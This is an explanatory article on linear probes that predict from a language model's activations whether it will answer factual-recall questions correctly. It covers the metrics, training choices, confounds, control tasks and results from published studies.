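# Linear probes for confidence in language models, and what tests of factual recall show about them

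## Confidence, factual recall and the claims at issue

A linear probe for confidence is a small classifier that predicts, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model will answer a question correctly. Language models tend to state wrong facts in the same confident tone as right ones, so a system with a reliable measure of their uncertainty could withhold a doubtful answer or look the fact up first. These probes often predict well on factual questions. Many researchers take this as evidence that a model represents its own uncertainty, but a probe can predict well for other reasons too, and much of the research on these probes is about distinguishing between these explanations.

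### What it means for a model to be unsure

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the question "What is the common name of Sciurus carolinensis?" If a model gives the right answer, the eastern gray squirrel, in what sense could it still have been unsure?

One sense of confidence is how a model behaves over repeated attempts at a question. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a program draws from those probabilities, so the same question can yield "eastern gray squirrel" on one run and "red squirrel" on the next. Teplica and colleagues ran each question 32 times and recorded the share of right answers. Another sense is stated confidence: the model might write "I think", or give a percentage when asked. The sense that matters most for probes is an internal state that differs between questions the model can answer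 and questions it cannot, whether or not the wording of the answer hints at it. Researchers train a probe on the record of right and wrong answers to look for that state.

The share of right answers is a usable proxy for knowledge, with some odd cases. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks numbers at random. The share also depends on how the question is worded. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates facts that a model gets right under every tested phrasing from those it gets right under only some. A success rate therefore measures how a model performs on a particular prompt, and only loosely whether it knows the fact.

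### Tokens, layers and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at one token can take in material from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

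x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector for token i after layer ℓ, and a and m are the attention and MLP updates. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A hidden activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A linear probe multiplies each entry of that vector by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a score. Researchers fit the weights on examples whose outcomes they already know, and leave the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer of a neural network contributes.

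Linear probes are deliberately simple. A weighted sum can do little computing of its own, so when a probe succeeds, the information was probably already present in a plain form. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model could encode its uncertainty in a form that a weighted sum misses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence that models encode concepts as directions in activation space, which a linear probe can detect. They conclude that this is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

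### Why the answer's own probability is not enough

A probe can be useful even though the model already assigns a probability to every token it writes, because those probabilities mix doubt about content with doubt about wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with two scenarios about the capital of France. In the first, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In the second, it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, comes to 0.94 in both, yet the model in the second scenario has very little doubt about the capital. Adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning lowers the second scenario's entropy to 0.33 and leaves the first at 0.94.

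An answer's length also affects its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 0.9 per token, a one-token answer scores 0.9 and a six-token answer scores 0.53, even if the model is equally sure of the fact. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that it assumes long answers are no more doubtful than short ones, which is sometimes false.

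Kadavath and colleagues found that the problem shrinks on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the whole answer is one letter and the wording is fixed. In this format, the probabilities their largest models assigned closely matched how often the answers were correct. Fine-tuning for chat can undo this calibration. The same team's models looked badly miscalibrated after further training on human preferences, although a single adjustment to the spread of their probabilities corrected most of the error on three separate tests. The raw probability of an answer is therefore a poor guide when a chat model is asked open questions, which is part of Teplica and colleagues' stated reason for using a probe.

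### Judging the question and judging the answer

Kadavath and colleagues also named two quantities that later work still distinguishes. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. They measured it by showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer was true or false, and reading off the probability the model gave to "true". P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction, made from the question alone, of how likely the model is to answer correctly. Its target is the share of sampled answers that are correct.

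Suppose the model names the squirrel correctly on 70% of runs. The ideal P(IK) is then 0.7 whatever the model writes on a given run, while the ideal P(True) is near 1 for "eastern gray squirrel" and near 0 for "red squirrel". P(True) also concerns a fact about squirrels, which is the same for every model, whereas P(IK) concerns what one particular model has learned.

What a probe can estimate depends on where it reads the model's activations. A question-only probe reads them after the question and before any answer token, so it can estimate P(IK) but has no access to the answer the model then gives. An after-answer probe reads them at or just after the answer, so its estimate can depend on that answer. The two signals overlap because a model that usually answers a question correctly is likely to have done so this time. To account for this overlap, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*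 (2026) estimates P(IK) from 20 sampled answers per question and tests whether the after-answer signal adds information beyond that estimate.

Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor was not strictly a linear probe, because they trained the entire model along with the added output. Teplica and colleagues fitted theirs to stored activations without changing the model. This difference affects how to interpret the results, because training the whole model can create a signal that was not there before.

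### Ranking well and being calibrated

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank answers well, giving right ones higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score can also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right.

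Neither calibration nor the ability to rank answers guarantees the other. Take a model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. A predictor that gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them. A predictor that gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one ranks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but is badly calibrated. Discarding the least trustworthy tenth of a model's answers requires only ranking, while telling a reader that an answer has an 80% chance of being right requires calibration. Ranking is more direct evidence of whether the activations hold any information about correctness, since anyone with labelled examples can rescale a score that ranks well to calibrate it.

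### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how a language model gets from a factual question to its answer. The paper studies unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the model must supply an attribute (Apple) given a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership). It describes three steps.

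1. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token with information about the subject.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last position in the prompt, where the model will produce its next token.
3. In the upper layers, attention at that last position draws the requested attribute out of the enriched subject vector.

The evidence comes mostly from blocking parts of the model's computation and measuring the effect. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the relation's tokens, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens, at somewhat later layers, lowered it by up to 60%. To examine the enrichment, they translated the subject's vector into the words it most strongly promoted. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the list from the model GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".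 In GPT-2, cancelling the early MLP updates removed about 88% of the related words, while cancelling attention updates removed less than 30%. The extraction step appeared in about 68% of GPT-2's answers, meaning that at some layer the word that attention most strongly promoted at the last position was the word the model then produced.

The outline fits newer models less neatly. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced the enrichment step in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found that a fact needs processing by several layers, often with gaps between them, and that for about 80% of facts a second set of layers could do the same work. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that when a fact depends on a year named in the prompt, the last position also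 draws information directly from the year, in parallel with the route through the subject.

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) confirmed in four models that the relation begins to control the output at the last position well before the subject does, and measured the delay by swapping vectors between prompts. In the early layers, replacing the vector at the word "France" with the one for "Japan" changed the answer to match in 90% to 100% of cases, while the same swap at the last position changed it in about 2%. Information about the country was therefore in the model from the start, at the country's name, but did not yet control the output at the last position.

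Geva and colleagues kept only the queries that the model answered correctly, as did Hochman and colleagues, so their work describes successful recall. It leaves open what happens inside a model that lacks the fact, and a confidence probe has to detect those cases. Their work also suggests how a probe could go wrong, since the activations at the end of a question may hold a great deal about Joe Montana even if the model never learned where his mother was born.

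### Why recall questions became the standard test

Most studies of confidence probes use recall questions, which a model answers mainly by retrieving a fact it learned in training. The most familiar source is TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers. Researchers use recall questions partly because a program can grade short answers by comparing strings, which doesn't work for summaries. Teplica and colleagues, for example, count an answer as right if it contains any accepted answer, ignoring capitalization. Automatic grading makes it practical to use thousands of questions with dozens of samples each, which are needed to train a probe on success rates.

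The questions also need to cover both facts the model has learned and facts it has not, so that the probe has two groups to separate. Trivia questions cover both, but which facts have been learned differs from model to model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, caution against assuming that a model knows whatever was in its training data, including Wikipedia, because models do not learn everything they process. Researchers therefore sample each model's answers and label the questions separately for each model.

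The trivia questions a model gets right tend to be about well-known subjects and to be easy for other models and for people. A probe that tracked how well known the subject is, or how easy the question is, would therefore do well on a trivia test without detecting anything about the model's own state.

### Four claims

Reports of successful probes can support conclusions of very different strength. Four are worth keeping apart.

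1. Prediction: a model's hidden activations predict whether its answers are correct.
2. Advantage: they do so better than an outside predictor, one with no access to those activations.
3. Content: what the activations carry is the model's chance of being right, and not merely familiarity, difficulty or endorsement.
4. Use: the model's behaviour depends on the signal.

The prediction claim requires only that a probe beat chance on questions it was not trained on. That result is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The advantage claim also requires the probe to beat a predictor that uses only the question, such as a count of its words or a separate language model that guesses whether the first model will answer correctly. If that predictor does equally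 well, the activations may still contain the information, but the probe's success gives no reason to think the model has special access to its own state.

The content claim is harder to establish, because several other properties correlate with correctness. Familiarity is how much the model has learned about the person or thing in the question, whether or not it has learned the fact asked for. Difficulty is how hard the question is for models in general, and Kadavath and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their P(IK) predictor might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" Endorsement is the model's acceptance of its own answer, which can be as firm for a popular misconception as for a truth. Testing the content claim requires cases where these properties don't match correctness, such as an obscure fact about a famous person or an error that the model repeats every time.

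The use claim is that the signal a probe finds affects what the model does. A probe shows that the signal can be extracted using labelled data, but Belinkov stresses that this leaves open whether the model uses it. In experiments Belinkov describes, probes recovered a property from models that didn't need it for their training task. Agarwal's transplants show something related in factual recall, where information about the subject can stay at one position for many layers before it affects the output. The direct test of the use claim is to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model hedges, declines or answers differently. Even a positive result needs careful interpretation because, as Barez and colleagues note, such a change can disturb several features at once. The use claim can also be true if the content claim is false. For example, a model could decline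 questions about unfamiliar people because of a familiarity signal alone, which only partly tracks whether the model is right.

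## How a confidence probe is trained and scored

To test the prediction claim, researchers choose questions, sample the model's answers, grade them, record an activation for each question, fit the probe, and evaluate it on held-out questions. Teplica and colleagues used a typical version of this procedure on eight open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, because they wanted a measure to track while they disabled parts of each model. Most of the steps involve a choice that can change the final score without changing what the model knows.

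### From answers to labels

Teplica and colleagues took between 2,048 and 8,192 questions from each dataset. Every prompt began with five solved examples, which kept the answers in a consistent format. The model attempted each question 32 times, and the share of right answers became the question's label, so 15 right answers gave a label of 0.47. This label is only an estimate of the model's true success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the share in 32 samples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

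Grading adds more error on some datasets than on others. To check their string matching, the team read 100 answers by the smallest model in the study from each of two datasets. String matching gave the same grade as the human reader on 98 of the TriviaQA answers, but on only 86 of those from WebQuestions, another set of open factual questions. Of the 14 misgraded WebQuestions answers, 11 were right but marked wrong because of an unexpected format. The other three were marked right because they contained a matching answer, but the model had added details that made them wrong.

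Errors like these limit the score any probe can reach. That model's measured accuracy on WebQuestions was 29%, so suppose the program marked 29 of the 100 answers as right. Three of those would really be wrong, and 11 of the 71 marked as wrong would really be right. A perfect probe that gave every truly right answer the same high score and every truly wrong answer the same low score would get an AUROC of only about 0.87 against these labels.

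Random grading errors mostly add noise to the training labels, but systematic errors can bias what the probe learns. If a model tends to write dates in a format that the grading program doesn't accept, its correct answers to date questions will be marked wrong, and the probe can learn to give those questions low scores.

Many researchers now have a second language model grade the answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared this with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. On the science questions of SciQ, ROUGE-L labels agreed with a human grader 55% of the time and the language model's labels 94% of the time. On TriviaQA the figures were 85% and 98%. Probes trained on the language model's labels also reached the highest AUROC, but the team treated that model's labels as the truth in testing too, so some of the advantage may come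 from using the same grader for both. That grader failed on a sample of claims about books, marking every claim true, and the team switched to a different one for that kind of text.

### Fitting the weights

For each question, Teplica and colleagues stored the last layer's output at the question's last token, which makes theirs a question-only probe. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns the activation h into a probability p:

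p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight per entry of h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training searches for the w and b that give the lowest average cross-entropy loss, which for a question with label y is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This loss is smallest when p equals y. Its slope with respect to the total w · h + b is p − y. If the label is 0.47 and the probe outputs 0.80, the next training step lowers the total in proportion to the gap of 0.33.

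A good fit to the training questions is weak evidence that a probe works. For Llama 2 7B, the probe has a weight for each of the 4,096 entries in an activation, but only 1,638 training questions (80% of 2,048). With more weights than examples, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Teplica and colleagues therefore held out the other 20% of the questions for testing. They also trained slowly and used dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training to keep the probe from relying too heavily on a few of them.

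There is a simpler way to choose the weights, with nothing to tune. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the activations of the questions a model got right, average those of the questions it got wrong, and take the difference:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means the activation lies on the "right" side of the midpoint.

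Suppose activations have only two entries, and average (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. The difference between these averages is w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activation (5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (2.5, 0), so its score is (2.5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 1.5.

The difference of means uses only the two averages. Logistic regression also adjusts for how entries vary together, which can improve the fit but makes it more prone to fitting chance patterns in the training set. The difference of means needs little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got solid results with 160 questions, and their results with 2,560 were as good as with the full 48,540.

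### Scoring the ranking

Suppose this probe scores four held-out questions.

| Activation | Score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 1.5 | right |
| (4, 1) | 0.9 | wrong |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 0.4 | right |
| (1, 1) | −0.9 | wrong |

AUROC compares the score of every right answer with the score of every wrong one, which makes four pairs here. One right answer scored 1.5, higher than both wrong answers. The other scored 0.4, which is higher than the wrong answer at −0.9 but lower than the one at 0.9. The probe orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

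AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling them all, or passing them through σ, would leave it at 0.75. It also requires no cut-off between "knows" and "doesn't know". AUROC therefore suits the difference of means, whose scores are distances, not probabilities.

### Scoring the probabilities

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The usual method sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

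ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Say a probe gives 60 of 100 answers a probability of about 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 about 0.3, and 14 of them (35%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The results of Teplica and colleagues include a probe with good calibration but poor ranking. They measured discrimination by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of right and wrong answers that the probe correctly identifies, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.034 and a balanced accuracy of 0.78. For Gemma 2 9B on a set of school science questions, the ECE was similar, at 0.035, but the balanced accuracy was only 0.58. Gemma answered 91% of those questions correctly, so a probe could get a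 low ECE just by giving every question a confidence of about 0.91.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibrating a probe lets people interpret its outputs as probabilities, but doesn't establish that those probabilities are the model's own degrees of belief.

### Other things to train a probe to predict

Researchers call the share of right answers a soft label. The alternative is a binary label from a single answer, usually the one the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token. For a question-only probe, the activation is the same on all 32 runs and the cross-entropy loss is linear in y, so training on the share gives the same loss as training on 32 separate yes-or-no labels. For this probe, a single binary label is a noisier version of the same target. An after-answer probe needs a separate label for each answer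 because the activation changes with the answer.

Both kinds of label require reference answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid them by training the probe to predict how much the model's answers disagree. They sample ten answers to a question and use another language model to group them, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

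H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while groups of seven, two and one give 0.80. The team splits the questions into "high" and "low" at the threshold that makes the values within each half as similar as possible, then fits a logistic regression to those labels. The sampling happens only in training. Afterwards, the probe needs one activation from one run.

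Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe tracked uncertainty or some fixed property of the questions by giving the model a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. This is decent evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty, but adding a passage also changes much else about the prompt.

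These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, with average differences of at most 3 AUROC points either way. On datasets left out of training, they did better by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest this may be because disagreement is a property of the model itself and so is easier to read from its activations, or because correctness probes learn which topics in a particular dataset are hard. However, the labels train the probe to count some errors as confidence, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0.

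*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes another way to get labels when the only questions with reference answers are too easy for the model. The method alters the model so that it becomes unsure about easy questions, trains a linear probe on the altered model, and then applies the probe to the original model on hard questions.

Some researchers add a third category to true and false. A probe with only those two categories places a statement the model has learned nothing about somewhere between them, in the same place as a statement with strong evidence on both sides. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines a class called "neither", for statements where what the model has learned doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. *Does It Know?* trains a probe without labels to sort inputs into true, false and uncertain,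 and finds that setting aside the uncertain ones makes the remaining judgements more accurate. It tests the probe on news events dated after the model's training data ends, which the model can't have learned about. These probes judge statements put to the model, so their results don't translate directly into predictions about answers the model will give.

### More elaborate linear models

A Bayesian linear model replaces each single weight with a range of plausible weights, given the data. On its own, that describes uncertainty about the probe, which is a separate matter from the language model's uncertainty about an answer. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, connect the two with a more indirect design. They fit Bayesian models that predict each layer's activations from those of the layer before, one set on questions the language model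 got right and another on questions it got wrong. For a new question, they ask which set predicts the activations better, using the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

log [ p(change at layer l | layer l − 1, right) / p(change at layer l | layer l − 1, wrong) ]

A final linear model combines these ratios into one score. On multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, the method did little better than a plain linear probe, which applies the same final step to the raw activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method's AUROC was 0.8119, against 0.8112 for the plain probe. For Qwen3 8B, it was 0.8291 against 0.8289. Across all four models that Dakhmouche and colleagues tested, the best Bayesian version gained no more than 0.001, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

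### Choosing the token and the layer

Kossen and colleagues tried probes on both the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. The question-only probe scored slightly lower, but it can flag a doubtful question before the model has written anything. Comparing probe scores across papers means little if only one of the probes had access to the answer.

Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each of several layers and keep the best. Teplica and colleagues instead used the last layer throughout. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that performance on TriviaQA was poor in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the model. They used a separate set of 10,000 TriviaQA questions only to pick the layer.

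That precaution matters because searching many layers can produce a high score by chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a text contradicts what a model remembers, then applied them to a new task. On one comparison of 108 claims with 62, the AUROC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. When Yen replaced the probe with random directions, 95% of them scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at layer 28. The probe's 0.98 is outside that range, but after correction for the 21 layers searched, it was significant under only some ways of drawing the random directions.

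Most trivia tests use far more questions, so random directions should be less likely to score well by chance. The episode still shows that 0.5 is not always the right baseline for a probe's AUROC, because many arbitrary directions will separate the groups in a small test set when those groups differ in several ways at once.

### Related questions on both sides of the split

A held-out question is a fair test only if the probe wasn't trained on closely related questions. Suppose a dataset has ten questions about Joe Montana, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. The probe can learn that the model does well on questions about Montana, recognise his name in the activation, and score well on the two test questions without detecting any uncertainty.

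Overlap between training and test data can also lower a score. Yen's data came in pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe gave the second text the wrong label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both texts of each pair in the same set raised it to 0.56. For recall questions, a safer split keeps all questions about one person or thing in the same set, and a stricter one also holds out whole kinds of question, such as those about birthplaces.

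### Format cues and unbalanced data

Some datasets mix question formats, and the format alone can predict the label. Kossen and colleagues' probes for Llama 2 7B scored very high on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, even in early layers. They think this is probably because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions. Sampled answers to those questions disagree less because they have only two possible meanings, so a probe can do well just by spotting a yes-or-no question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can pick the right letter by chance.

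Unbalanced data distorts some measures more than others. If a model is right 91% of the time, a probe that always predicts "right" has an accuracy of 91%. Balanced accuracy and AUROC are better measures because both would be 0.5, the same as for random guessing. But at that rate, a test set of 200 questions would contain only 18 wrong answers, and a few unusual ones could still shift the AUROC noticeably.

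AUROC also does not measure how useful a warning will be in practice, which depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a probe's cut-off flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of the model's answers are wrong, about 89% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, 1,000 answers include 50 wrong ones, and the probe flags 40 of these along with 95 right answers. Only about 30% of the flagged answers are then wrong, although the probe separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases.

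### Shuffled labels and control tasks

One common safeguard is to retrain the probe on scrambled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes shuffling the correctness labels in the training set at random while keeping everything else the same, including the activations and the test labels. The retrained probe should score close to chance. If it doesn't, something in the pipeline is leaking or the test set is too small to trust. But passing this check doesn't show that the original probe detects confidence. A probe that relied entirely on familiarity would also pass, because shuffling the labels breaks their links with familiarity, difficulty and question format as well as with the activations.

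Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a more informative check while studying probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

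A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising words. This is a strong reason to use linear probes, although the linear probe also had to memorise a lot to score 71.2% on a meaningless task with 45 possible labels.

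Researchers can run a similar test on recall questions by giving every person in the dataset a random label, shared by all questions about that person, and checking whether a probe can predict the label on new questions about the same people. If it can, the probe can recognise people, and doing so will raise its score on a random split.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to AUROC. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a chain of reasoning will help a model reach the right answer. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the paper shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels score 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC higher on average than those trained on the shuffled labels.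 A similar test for a confidence probe would shuffle labels only among questions of the same type, such as birthplace questions, to show whether the probe does more than tell easy types from hard ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks for assuming that random labels are unrelated to the activations. The activations contain each word's identity, so a method that is good at extracting information will also do well on the control task. The paper's own method scored 74.5% on it, which made the method look unselective, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it was selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly someone who has the activations can encode the labels. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer code, and the measure depends less on how researchers tune the probe.

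None of these checks compares the probe with a predictor that has no access to the probed model's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* makes this comparison with a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the text, and other researchers use a second model's activations. These comparisons are relevant to the advantage claim.

### Which choices make a difference

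Papers on probes usually change several things at once, so it is hard to say why one probe beats another. Srey and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They tested 19 kinds of input to the probe on five models and seven datasets, with about 1,000 questions per dataset. Three datasets asked for short factual answers, two asked yes-or-no questions, and two were multiple choice. All the probes read the model's state while it answered, so the results are for after-answer probes.

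Within a single dataset, raw activations did better than most of the specially designed inputs, and combining the activations from every layer didn't help. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network made little difference when the input was already good. Between 128 and 256 labelled examples were enough to reach most of the achievable performance.

The prompt mattered more than the type of probe. The probes generally did worse when the model was prompted to give one sentence of reasoning before its answer than when it answered directly. Longer reasoning recovered some of the loss. But on a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma 3 12B's answers and the probes' assessments of them.

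Testing on new data changed which inputs worked best. The table gives average AUROCs for four of these inputs. The same-dataset figures cover all five models, but the others cover only Qwen3 8B, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, last answer token | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Average over layers and answer tokens | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
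| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio is the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the answer so far. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the activations differ from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the model's output. Internal variance was the weakest of the four within a dataset and by far the best on a new format. A probe with three weights is much less able than one with thousands to fit patterns specific to one dataset, such as patterns in trivia questions that are useless elsewhere. Neural-network probes, which can fit even more of these patterns, generally did worse than linear ones on new data.

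The ranking of inputs changed considerably when Srey and colleagues repeated the transfer test with Gemma 3 12B, so internal variance is not a general solution. Good results on trivia questions also don't guarantee good results on other factual text. When Srey and colleagues trained a linear probe on 256 claims from biographies written by Qwen3 8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set. Across eight other collections, on subjects such as films, cities and inventions, the probe averaged 0.62, while the entropy of the model's output, which requires no training, averaged 0.68.

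## How well probes predict correct answers to factual questions

### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early test of the prediction claim, on language models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers and made one training example from each answer. A question with 20 right answers appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They trained the whole model, along with an added output, to predict these labels.

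On trivia questions kept out of training, the largest model's P(IK) predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. For the AUROC, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. The predictor was trained only on bare questions, but its output also changed when the prompt included relevant information. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the predicted probability rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came first.

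Calibration was worse on other tasks. The table compares a predictor trained only on TriviaQA with one trained on the first four tasks listed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for known, 0 for unknown). Lower scores are better, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | Brier | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier |
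|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were much too low. On story completion, it gave nearly every item a low probability, and its Brier score was worse than if it had always predicted 0.5. So even where the ranking carried over, the probabilities often needed recalibrating on the new task.

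### A direction learned from trivia questions

Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left their models unchanged. They tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, applying the difference-of-means probe to the activation at the end of the question. The models always gave their most probable answer, so each question had a single right-or-wrong label.

The team learned a direction from TriviaQA and applied it to five other datasets without refitting. Notable People has questions about birth years, Cities about which country a city is in, and Medals about which country won a given Olympic event. The other two datasets were simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

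They compared the probe with two alternatives. The first was a logistic regression that used only the question's text. A separate OpenAI model turned each question into 3,072 numbers, and the regression learned from these which trivia questions the tested model got right. The second was stated confidence, where they asked the model for the percentage chance that it could answer correctly. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

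| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable People | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

A direction learned from trivia predicted which questions about cities and birth years a model would answer correctly. It ranked them well above chance in all six models, which is good evidence that probes can predict correct answers, because those questions look quite different from trivia. The direction was much weaker on Medals and close to chance on GSM8K, where the models had to give the final number without working and got only 11% to 44% of the problems right.

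On TriviaQA, however, the text classifier, a logistic regression, beat the probe for five of the six models. A version built from decision trees beat it for all six, by 3 to 11 points, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. Part of this gap may come from the probe's simpler fitting method. Even so, someone with labelled examples could predict a model's success on TriviaQA better than the probe does, without looking inside the model.

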